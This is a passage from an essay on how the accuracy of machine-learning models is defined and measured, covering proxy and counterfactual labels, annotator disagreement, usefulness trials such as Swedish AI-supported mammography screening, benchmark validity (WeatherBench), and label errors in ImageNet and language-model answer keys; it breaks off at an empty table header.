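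The example of label bias is realistic, since the project's database counted transferred patients as alive.

The label in the last row is correct, because the patient did survive. Caruana and colleagues mention that patients with asthma could be relabelled as deaths to reflect the care they received, but note that this would confound care with death. It would also add false records to the dataset.

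Removing the bias takes information that the labels don't contain. Tal wants decision makers and developers to state what should stay equal in the imagined scenario, and then to test hypotheses about how the real situation differed from it. In this case, someone had to know that hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care. Statistical methods for estimating causal effects can help with the next step, but Tal thinks people still need clinical judgement to decide which comparison matters.

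The distinction between target specification bias and a proxy label is less sharp than the table suggests, since one could call survival in hospital a proxy for survival at home. Tal accepts that people may use "proxy" that broadly, but objects that this would hide a practical difference. A developer who has used cost in place of illness can look for a better label, but no hospital has a record of whether a patient it admitted would have died at home.

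### The objection that machine learning only predicts what happens

A machine learning researcher might reply that supervised learning is designed to find associations in data, not to predict what would happen in imaginary circumstances. If those associations also hold for new patients from the same population, the model has done what it was built to do and should count as accurate for that population.

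Tal answers that this objection confuses intended labels with target variables. Even error-free death records are stand-ins for what the users want to know. Whether they are adequate stand-ins depends on how the users define their target, so even accurate records may be inadequate. Tal adds that the target is usually a latent variable.

This is a good answer to anyone who proposes using the pneumonia model to guide admissions, but it is much less convincing where users want to know the actual outcome. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest care planning and psychological support as uses that would avoid the problems of treatment decisions. A family preparing for the possible death of a relative in hospital wants to know the risk under the care the relative is getting. If the relative has asthma and is in intensive care for that reason, the lower risk is the right one, and a figure adjusted to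 describe treatment at home would frighten the family needlessly.

In such a case the only remaining gap is between the probability the family wants and the records, which show only who died. Tal might say that label and target still differ because a probability is a latent variable, but that doesn't make the labels biased. If 1,000 patients each have an 8% risk of death, about 80 of them will die, and the death rate is as likely to slightly overestimate the risk as to slightly underestimate it. Labels and target differ systematically only if the records come from conditions other than those in the target's definition. Tal's reply therefore depends on the target being counterfactual, and the point about latent variables adds little. For people who want to know what will happen under present care, the objection stands as long as that care doesn't change.

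### Predicting a poverty survey

The philosopher Alexander Mussgnug reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from an example that involves no counterfactuals. Governments and aid agencies need to know where people are poor, but in many African countries household surveys are expensive and may be more than ten years apart. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate poverty from satellite images or mobile phone records, using survey results as labels. They describe this as predicting poverty. Mussgnug argues that it replaces the original problem of measuring poverty with the easier one of predicting a particular survey's results.

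One of Mussgnug's examples is a project in Rwanda that used phone records to predict a wealth index. The researchers calculated the index from eight telephone survey questions about household size, the number of children, access to electricity and whether the respondent owned a refrigerator, radio, television, bicycle or motor scooter. According to Mussgnug, they offered no evidence that the index was a valid measure of poverty or suitable for policy, and only the supplementary materials described how they built it. A model could predict this index very well and still be bad at identifying who is poor.

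Mussgnug argues that it isn't enough for developers to check the model against the survey and economists to check the survey against poverty, because the model's errors may be related to poverty in ways that neither check would reveal. Some arithmetic supports this. If the model's estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the survey index, and the index has a correlation of 0.8 with poverty, the correlation between the estimates and poverty could be anything from 0.28 to 1. At the upper end, the model measures poverty better than the survey does, and developers would count its improvements on the survey as errors.

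Mussgnug's example is independent of Tal's, but the theory behind it draws on Tal's earlier work on how scientists calibrate instruments. Mussgnug proposes that developers treat a model as a measuring instrument that they have calibrated against a survey. The Rwandan example supports only part of Tal's argument. It is a reason to distinguish the label from the target, because a list of possessions is arguably just a proxy label for poverty. But poverty is an actual condition of households, so the example is not a reason to think that users usually want a counterfactual target.

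### Who specifies the target

Measuring accuracy as closeness to the target users have in mind requires someone to define that target. Tal acknowledges that patients, doctors, administrators, insurers and policymakers may want different definitions of the same variable, and recommends an inclusive consultation about the aims of prediction. But Tal doesn't explain what to do if the people consulted still disagree. A model might then have several accuracies, one for each definition, and its developers would have an incentive to report the highest.

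The pneumonia project shows how much can depend on how the outcome is defined. Its sponsors wanted to cut costs, and Cooper and colleagues (2005) cite an estimate that treating a patient in hospital cost 18 to 28 times as much as treating one at home. Patients presumably cared more about recovering quickly and without complications. In that later study, the team replaced death alone with a broader "dire outcome", which meant that the patient died within 30 days, went into intensive care for one of several emergencies or had a severe complication. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, and 45 of those 79 did not die. A model that identified every patient who died, and no others, would have missed more than half of the patients who had a dire outcome.

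The people who build a model often decide what it should predict as they go along. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had made that choice. The data scientists often began with a vague concept, such as a patient's need for healthcare or the authenticity of a student's writing, and looked for something in their existing data that could represent it. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, usable in other settings and affordable. If one candidate proved hard to predict, they might swap it for another. They sometimes combined several outcomes into one, or gave up on the project.

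Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these habits are, but they make match rates harder to interpret. If developers drop the targets their models predict badly, a high score may partly reflect that they chose an easy target. A hospital that asked for a model of healthcare need could receive one that predicts something else very accurately. This supports Tal's view that someone should compare the label with what the users wanted.

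The interviews also raise a difficulty for Tal's account, which starts with a definition and works down to the data. Guerdan and colleagues think such advice often doesn't suit people who have to use whatever data they have. They also found that improvising sometimes produced good solutions that would have been hard to plan. And users may not know exactly what they want until they see what the data can offer. It seems reasonable to let users revise the target during a project, as long as they make the change themselves and have a better reason than getting a higher score.

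### What match rates are still good for

In their pneumonia research, Cooper and colleagues (1997) wrote that high predictive accuracy was probably necessary for a useful decision aid but not sufficient. They suggested a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to the model. If those doctors sent more patients home than the other doctors did, and their patients did at least as well, that would be evidence in the model's favour. Such a trial would not require anyone to know how a particular patient would have fared if treated elsewhere. However, it would test whether the model is useful to doctors, and a model could pass because doctors ignored it when it was wrong.

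Tal would like developers to report accuracy relative to the counterfactual target, with a margin for what they don't know, but concedes that methods for doing this in machine learning "are still in their infancy". Match rates are still useful for the internal checks that Tal accepts. A model that fails to match the labels on new cases from the same hospitals has probably learned patterns peculiar to its training set, so there is little point in asking how well it predicts deaths at home. Tal allows that passing this check may be enough for some low-stakes uses.

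## Three views that reject a single standard of accuracy

Some researchers doubt that either label matching or Tal's standard, closeness to the target variable, can define accuracy for every purpose. One group would score a model against several sets of labels and report all the results. Another would ask whether people are better off when the model is in use. A third would ask what conclusion someone wants to draw from a score and whether the evidence supports it. All three agree with Tal that a match rate is not enough, but they disagree with Tal and one another about what should replace it.

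### Several ground truths for one problem

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth results from choices about where and when to observe, what to record, which categories to use and who assigns them. Someone else could have chosen differently and produced another ground truth for the same problem.

Högberg and colleagues take one of their examples from Mars. Researchers assessing landing sites for a rover trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues say nobody can tell which ground truth is right without knowing how the mission planners will use it. The planners would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which distinctions matter for the rover.

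Part of that rise probably comes from merging the classes. An answer that matches one of the 14 classes still matches after the merge, so merging can't lower a given model's score. Merging all 14 into one class, "ground", would give every model 100%. The second score therefore doesn't mean that the second model is better at identifying Martian terrain. If the broad classes put firm gravel and soft sand together, the labels from the higher-scoring model wouldn't help the rover avoid the sand.

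Högberg and colleagues conclude that reliability is "situated", meaning that a model is reliable only in a particular context. They want dataset makers to record their choices, and developers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, but they don't propose a number for reliability. The choice of labels can matter even for handwritten digits, where labels seem especially safe. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares the same models' scores on original labels and on labels newly collected from people. On images that people read differently, models trained on synthetic labels did about 23 to 32% worse against the new labels.

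Tal would agree that the purpose comes first, since the users define the target variable. But Tal holds that the labels can be wrong about that variable once the users have defined it. Högberg and colleagues are reluctant to say this, because they reject the idea of a ground truth that exists independently, before anyone identifies it. Another of their examples makes that position hard to sustain. In a catalogue of new craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if there were photographs from before and after the impact. Högberg and colleagues remark that some "genuinely fresh" craters were probably mislabelled as a result. That is possible only if a crater can be fresh regardless of its label, which is Tal's point.

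### Disagreement as information

Annotators, the people who label data, often give different answers to the same question. Developers usually keep the majority answer and discard the rest. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that this makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Plank also complains that most papers on learning from varied answers still score their models against a single label.

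*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak from strong perspectivism. Under weak perspectivism, developers collect many opinions about each item and then reduce them to one label. Under strong perspectivism, they keep all the opinions through training and testing. Basile and colleagues think this matters in medicine too, and cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which the chance-corrected agreement between graders (kappa) was only 0.25.

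Scoring models against all the annotators' answers, instead of only the majority label, can reverse which model scores better. Suppose six of ten annotators call an email polite and four call it impolite. One model gives "polite" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.6. Log loss is −ln q, where q is the probability a model gave to the recorded answer, so lower is better. Against the majority label, "polite", the first model has the lower loss, 0.01 compared with 0.51. Averaged over all ten answers, the first model's loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61, or 1.85, while the second's is 0.67.

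| Probability given to "polite" | Loss against the majority label | Loss against the full split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The confident model is better than the hesitant one if the right answer is "polite", and worse if the right answer is that people are divided. Plain accuracy scores them the same, since both favour "polite".

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on real data. They trained pairs of models, one on majority labels and one on all the annotators' answers, and measured how far each model's predictions were from the spread of those answers. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the log loss against the full split minus the lowest log loss any model could achieve, so a perfect match scores 0. In the email example, the two models would score 1.18 and 0.

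| Data | Answers per item | Accuracy: majority labels / all answers | KL divergence: majority labels / all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, many of them ambiguous | 50 | 78.5% / 78.1% | 0.596 / 0.406 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | 51.8% / 55.3% | 0.367 / 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% / 52.0% | 0.430 / 0.361 |

On the photographs and the politeness data, both models in a pair had practically the same accuracy, but their distance from the annotators' answers differed clearly. Singh and colleagues give an average reduction in distance of 32%, but that figure is for the photographs alone, and the average over the three datasets is about 20%. Models trained on all the answers predictably came closer to them, because the training rewarded that. The more useful finding is that accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

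*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams had to predict either the spread of annotators' answers to each item or the answer each annotator would give, instead of a single label. In one item, Steve says "hi!" to someone entering a room, who replies "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the reply as 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. Predicting individual annotators' answers was difficult. On a dataset about irony, the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

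The organisers also stopped using log loss, because earlier research had found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. In the email example, the hesitant model has a loss of 0.67 even though it reproduces the split exactly, while a model that gives 0.9 to an email everyone calls polite is slightly off but has a loss of 0.11. For some of the datasets, the organisers instead used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. On that measure, the example's original two models score 0.78 and 0, so their order is the same as with log loss.

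### Whether any model is still wrong

If there are many legitimate ground truths, a developer whose model does badly on one can point to another, and if this were taken far enough, no model would be wrong.

Högberg and colleagues offer a partial answer, because they ask developers to compare results on several ground truths rather than pick one. Some models will do badly on all of them. For example, a model that gave "impolite" a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 4.61 against the majority label and 2.77 against the full split. People who accept variation can also still reject some answers. Plank distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention, and one of the competition's datasets came from an attempt to tell the two apart. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each of the 1,933 label-explanation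 pairs was valid. A label that none of them accepts in the second round is probably a mistake.

The competition used only the first round, though, so a system could score higher by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem, and say they don't know when it is possible.

Singh and colleagues go further than Plank. They argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the ground truth rather than a noisy estimate of it. This is plausible for politeness, since someone writing an email may want to know how many readers would take offence, but much less plausible for the photographs. If 60% of people say that a blurred picture shows a cat and 40% say a dog, the animal was still one or the other. Yet by their standard, a model that correctly gave "cat" a probability of 0.99 would score worse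 than one that gave it 0.6. Similarly, a split among the eight pathologists who re-read slides from German hospitals is a good reason for caution, but it does not give the probability that the lesion will harm the patient.

Tal's account handles both cases. The spread of opinion is the target variable if users want to know what readers will think, but it is only evidence about the target if they want to know about the animal or the lesion.

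Collecting these opinions also costs money. A budget of 10,000 answers buys one label each for 10,000 items or ten each for 1,000. By the Hoeffding bound given earlier, the margin on a match rate is 1.4 points with the first choice and 4.3 with the second. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget is better spent on labelling more items than on relabelling the same ones, but adds that the best allocation depends on the objective. Measuring how opinion divides on each item requires asking several people about it.

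### Usefulness in place of correspondence

Psychiatrists in the United States are much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder than in white patients with similar symptoms. A model trained on those diagnoses would probably reproduce this disparity. One remedy is to remove race from the data, but that would do harm for some diseases. Lupus is more common in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent, so a model trained without this information might miss it in the people most likely to have it.

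Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, use these two diseases to argue that developers often can't separate a biased label from a real difference between groups. Doctors define both diseases by agreed lists of criteria, and researchers don't fully understand the causes of either, so there is no independent standard for checking the diagnoses.

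Starke and colleagues therefore propose to stop asking whether a model corresponds to the facts. They draw on the philosopher William James, who held in 1907 that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean the same thing. They prefer a recent version by Hasok Chang, in which a statement is true in given circumstances if people need to believe it to act together effectively towards their aims. Chang adds that nobody can achieve this by decree or wishful thinking, because success also depends on how the world is. In medicine the aim is to make patients better, so Starke and colleagues would judge a model by whether it helps to do that.

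They would compare how patients fare under a program that ignores ethnicity and one that uses it. If the second program leads to better results for both Black and white patients, treating the two groups differently is useful and, in the pragmatic sense, true. They expect this result for lupus and perhaps the opposite for schizophrenia, but insist on testing both. A program might also use ethnicity to correct for the known overdiagnosis of schizophrenia.

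If one program helped the majority and hurt a minority, they suggest giving priority to whoever is worst off, a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls, rather than simply adding up the benefits. Regulators could refuse to approve a program that performs worse for ethnic minorities. They concede that "better" is hard to measure. For schizophrenia, researchers have used symptom scales, time in hospital, the share of patients who stop taking their medication and patients' own reports, and these may give different results. They also accept that where the causes of a disease are well understood, as with type 1 diabetes, careful work on the data may be enough.

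Tal and the pragmatists both refuse to treat existing diagnoses as the final standard, and both start from what the model is for. They disagree about what makes a prediction accurate. Tal thinks there is something about the patient that the model can get right or wrong, and the pragmatists would rather not rely on that. Their position is awkward when a model is useful but gives wrong answers. For example, if a model reported twice each patient's actual risk of infection, doctors might watch their patients more closely and the patients might do better, but a patient who asked about their own risk would be given the wrong number.

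But the practical proposal doesn't depend on the theory of truth. Someone who agrees with Tal about accuracy can still want to know whether a model helps patients before a hospital buys it.

### What a test of usefulness involves

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of roughly the kind the pragmatists want. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

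The researchers waited for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Measuring how often the software agreed with radiologists would have been quicker, but it would have counted a cancer that both missed as a success. The first row below comes from an earlier report on the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

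| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found. For the first group, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. The software also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

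The researchers mainly wanted to know whether using the software led to more missed cancers. The rate of interval cancers with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an upper limit below 1.20, so the software narrowly passed. The news site ecancer reported that AI had reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but the interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

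Even this trial did not show how much women benefited. Screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced afterwards. Some of the remaining additional cancers would presumably have caused trouble later, and finding them early may have saved lives, but others might never have caused any harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Higher sensitivity therefore still partly reflects agreement with the labels, because a harmless cancer counts towards it as much as a dangerous one.

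Random assignment sets the trial apart from an ordinary accuracy study. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* also used good labels (a biopsy or 24 months without cancer) for more than 250,000 Danish mammograms. But that study ran the software on old images, after the women had received their care. It could estimate how well the software picked out cancers, but could not show what radiologists would do with its advice.

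### Usefulness belongs to a model in its setting

A trial like the Swedish one evaluates the software together with the radiologists, the rules for sorting mammograms and the treatment that follows. The result may not carry over if a hospital changes any of these. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's results, and the software acts as a third reader. That might find more cancers, but it would not halve the radiologists' workload.

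A model can also be accurate without helping the people who have it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. The model alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Usefulness may also change over time. In a study of colonoscopy, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may explain the drop, but it would be a harm if the doctors had lost some of their skill.

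Trials are also slow. The Swedish results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. The trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), and a hospital buying a later version would have to judge whether the results still apply. The trial was also too small to reliably confirm the reduction it observed in interval cancer. If the true rates were the ones observed, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many, to have an 80% chance of confirming the reduction.

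The pragmatists can reply that the dependence on setting is a fact about medicine and reporting a match rate only hides it. Regulators already accept slow trials for drugs. Starke and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for software, from small safety tests to large trials in the patients who would use it. Such trials make sense for a product that will stay in use for years. But developers choosing among hundreds of versions of a model can't run a trial for each, and in practice they will score most of them against labels.

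### Accuracy claims with a stated purpose

Freiesleben and Zezulka don't look for a better quantity to measure. On their view, a score is neither valid nor invalid in itself. Only an inference from a score can be valid, and it needs further assumptions. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

which means that the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies the conclusion I. The four steps described earlier, from stating the conclusion to narrowing it, are a way of finding and testing A.

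Under a rival account in psychological testing, a test is valid if what it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka set this account aside because they are interested in what people may infer from benchmarks, not in what kind of thing a benchmark measures.

They sort the assumptions into five kinds of validity. Not every conclusion needs all five, but bolder conclusions usually need more of them.

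| Kind of validity | What it allows someone to conclude |
|---|---|
| Internal | The model would get about the same score on new cases from the same source |
| External | The score or ranking also holds on other relevant datasets and metrics |
| Content | The score reflects performance on the task that the benchmark stands for |
| Consequential | A better score means a more useful model in a particular application |
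| Auxiliary | The scores support a theoretical claim, such as that nobody could predict the outcome better |

### WeatherBench

One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies is WeatherBench, the dominant benchmark for machine-learning weather models. GraphCast was the first such model to beat a leading physics-based forecasting system on several of the benchmark's measures for forecasts some days ahead. Energy companies use forecasts of sun and wind to decide how much backup power they need. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the conclusion that a model with a higher rank on WeatherBench is more useful for this kind of planning.

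They find the internal validity high. The default test uses the most recent year of data, so each new year adds weather that older models were not trained on. The organisers allow for the dependence between consecutive days by training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. Content validity is also high, because the benchmark covers quantities that meteorologists consider important and uses measures that the World Meteorological Organization endorses.

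External validity is less clear. Nobody has been able to test the models at finer resolutions than the benchmark's own. Researchers have found that high-scoring models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, in which tiny changes in today's weather lead to large changes later. Climate change will also make future weather less like the training data.

The conclusion mostly fails on consequential validity. GraphCast tends to produce blurred forecasts at longer ranges, and a simple case suggests why a benchmark may reward this. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town has a squared error of 0 half the time and 10² + 10² = 200 the other half, or 100 on average. A forecaster who predicts a storm of strength 5 in both towns always has a squared error of 5² + 5² = 50, half the average for picking one town, even though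 this forecast describes weather that can't happen.

Energy planners also care about the direction of an error. If they expect too much sun, they may run short of power, but if they expect too little, they only have a surplus. Suppose each unit of shortfall costs $3 and each unit of surplus costs $1. A model that always predicts 8 units too much then costs $24, and one that always predicts 10 units too little costs $10, but the first scores better on an ordinary error measure. Planners also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast doesn't provide that information.

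Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the rankings can help users decide which model to use but aren't enough to decide it. They see this as a limit of current practice, since WeatherBench lets users add their own measures. An energy company could add one that penalizes a shortfall more than a surplus.

WeatherBench differs from Tal's examples because forecasts don't affect the weather, whereas hospitals changed the outcomes of pneumonia patients by treating them. WeatherBench therefore has no counterfactual target, yet a model that scores well on it can still be the wrong one to use. Tal's explanation of why match rates mislead thus covers only some cases.

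The labels are not pure observations either, because they come from ERA5, a dataset that combines measurements with the output of a physical model to fill gaps and correct errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention that ERA5 may be systematically wrong about rainfall. Tal would consider this a straightforward error in the standard, while Freiesleben and Zezulka would consider it evidence against some conclusions, such as those about floods, that makes little difference to others.

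### Who decides which inference was intended

Tal's argument about pneumonia fits the four steps. The conclusion is that patients with a low predicted risk are safe at home, the assumption is that survival in hospital predicts survival at home, and the patients with asthma are evidence against that assumption. On both accounts, the hospital should not rely on the model. But Tal would say that the score overstates the model's accuracy, whereas Freiesleben and Zezulka would say that it is a sound estimate of the model's error on hospital records, from which someone drew a mistaken conclusion.

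That difference lets a developer excuse a model that fails at home by saying that the score was only about hospital patients. The dispute then shifts from whether the model is accurate to what the developer meant, and companies can advertise a score without saying what they mean by it. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that it can be difficult to state a conclusion precisely enough to work out what it assumes. They also note that people mostly use benchmarks built by others, which gives users little control over whether the assumptions hold.

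The best reply is that a written conclusion can be checked. A hospital could refuse to buy a model until the seller signed a statement such as "of the patients this model rates safest, fewer than 1% will die if treated at home". The statement would make clear what evidence the seller needed, and a score on hospital records would not be enough. This works only if whoever relies on the score chooses the statement, because the seller could narrow the claim until it was true but no longer answered the hospital's question.

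## Whether imperfect labels still identify the better model

Hardt defends benchmarks on the assumption that wrong labels can lower two models' scores and still leave the better model ahead. Whether the better model stays ahead depends partly on how many labels are wrong, but more on whether the models make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose a task has two classes, each label is wrong with probability e, and the label errors have nothing to do with the model's errors. A model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match. Adding the two gives

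measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The better model still scores higher, but its lead falls from 5 points to 4, and a perfect model would score only 90%.

The lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the order holds until half of the labels are wrong, when every model scores 50%. The number of test cases needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a lead of 4 points takes about 56% more cases to detect than a lead of 5. Random label errors therefore harm a comparison about as much as a smaller test set would. With many classes, a model's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label, and measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e). The two models would then score 85.5% and 81%, still in the right order.

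### Errors that a model shares with its labels

Suppose a model has learned to repeat all of the labellers' mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, this model is right 90% of the time but scores 100%, while a perfect model scores 90%. The test ranks the worse model higher, and more test cases labelled the same way would only make that ranking look more certain.

A model can easily come close to this because developers usually train and test on the same kind of labels. If pathologists regularly call one kind of early melanoma benign, a model that learns the mistake gets a higher score.

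Whatever the pattern of errors, true and measured accuracy differ by at most e, the share of wrong labels, because matching a label differs from being right only where the label is wrong. With 10% wrong labels, a model that scores 86% is right between 76% and 96% of the time. Two models' scores can be off in opposite directions, so only a lead of more than 2e, or 20 points here, guarantees that the leader is better. The models people want to compare are usually much closer than that, so ranking them requires an assumption about which labels are wrong, even if few are.

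### One label each on more items

Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that the chance of picking the better of two binary classifiers (models that sort items into two classes) is highest when testers collect a single label per item and label as many items as the budget allows, rather than collecting several labels for each item and keeping the majority answer. The result holds for a sufficiently large budget and under the assumptions described below.

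The case of three votes per item shows roughly why. If each label is right with probability q, the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 1 − 2e again. A majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Dividing the majority's factor by the single label's factor gives 1 + 2q(1 − q), so voting enlarges the measured gap by at most a factor of 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items cuts the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which always helps more. This argument only compares bounds on the chance of a mistake, so the proof uses a sharper result about rare events, Cramér's theorem.

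Suppose a developer can afford 300 labels, each right 80% of the time, to compare two models. The models' true accuracies are 95% and 90%, and their errors are independent. With one label on each of 300 items, the better model leads by 3 points on average and scores higher about 91% of the time. With three labels on each of 100 items, combined by majority vote, it leads by 4 points on average but scores higher only about 82% of the time.

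The theorem covers only large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt directly calculated the chances of identifying the better model under nearly five billion combinations of settings. Using a single label per example was never worse by more than a rounding error. These calculations came from their mathematical model, not from trials with real annotators.

Only items on which the two models disagree can affect the comparison. The assumption called "no biased label accuracy" excludes systematic error. Under it, labels are right at least as often on items where only the better model is right as on items where only the worse model is right. Suppose only the better model is right on 8% of items and only the worse model on 3%, so the better model's true lead is 5 points.

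| Labels right where only the better model is right | Labels right where only the worse model is right | Measured lead of the better model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.8 × 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 4.0 points |
| 60% | 95% | 0.2 × 8 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.1 points |

In the second row, the worse model scores higher, and a larger test set makes this more certain. Voting would help here, because with eleven votes per item the better model would lead by about 1 point. Breaking the assumption doesn't always matter this much. A single label per item still did better than voting in two thirds of the settings in which Dorner and Hardt broke it.

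Voting can make the comparison correct in this example only because each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Dorner and Hardt assume this for every item, and they define the correct label as the one most of the annotator population would give. That definition suits a question such as whether an email is polite. But the theorem doesn't cover a case where most pathologists would misread a certain kind of lesion, and asking more of them would just confirm the mistake.

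Dorner and Hardt also say their advice doesn't apply when someone needs a model's actual error rate or when new items are expensive. The second exception probably covers much of medicine, where each new item requires another patient.

### What happened with ImageNet

ImageNet is the best-studied test of these ideas on real data. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets, and about 6% in ImageNet. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five paid online workers checked each one, except in the two largest collections with many flags, where they checked only a sample. Experts then reviewed some ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged, which raised the ImageNet estimate to nearly 20%. More than half of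 the problems they found were pictures to which two labels applied.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of models on the full test set unchanged, but it almost reversed the ranking on the pictures whose original labels were clearly wrong. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, ranked first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some of this reversal is unavoidable, since an answer that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one. But the models with the best scores by the original labels also repeated the labellers' mistakes more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the patterns in the errors. They could not tell whether this came from the training data or from years of choosing designs that did well on the test.

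The mislabelled pictures made up only 2.9% of the images the researchers used, too few to change the models' overall ranking. To imitate a noisier dataset, the researchers removed increasing numbers of correctly labelled pictures. Once mislabelled pictures made up 9% of those remaining, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when scored by the corrected labels. Many datasets outside research are probably at least that noisy.

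In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, collecting new pictures by following the original procedure. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, existing models scored about 11 to 14 points lower on it but ranked in the same order. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on which pictures were chosen. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because repeating the procedure would probably have repeated any systematic labelling mistake.

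In 2020, Beyer and colleagues improved the labels themselves by having experts record every label that applied to a picture. The models again ranked in the same order, but newer models' gains over older ones shrank. Removing random errors should instead widen the gaps, as from 4 points back to 5 in the first example. The smaller gains suggest that some of the measured progress came from learning which of several reasonable labels ImageNet's annotators tended to choose.

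In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt introduced ImageNot, a dataset that resembles ImageNet only in its size and number of classes. They chose pictures from the web whose surrounding text resembled the class. No one checked the pictures, so the labels are noisy. They then trained well-known model designs from scratch on the new data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and that each improved on its predecessors by the same relative amount as it had there.

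This is impressive evidence that ImageNet identified better designs, but weaker evidence about a particular trained model, which is what a hospital would buy. A design might also do well on both datasets because it is good at fitting any set of labels, including their quirks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models classify images better, but not about how often they go wrong.

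### Answer keys for language models

Test questions for language models come with an answer key or, for programming problems, automatic tests that a solution must pass. Since 2025, several teams have rechecked these keys and tests, and some found far more faults than Northcutt and colleagues did in older datasets.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review it with help from language models. The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives the percentage of text-only questions that each of seven models answered correctly before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer the reviewers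 changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
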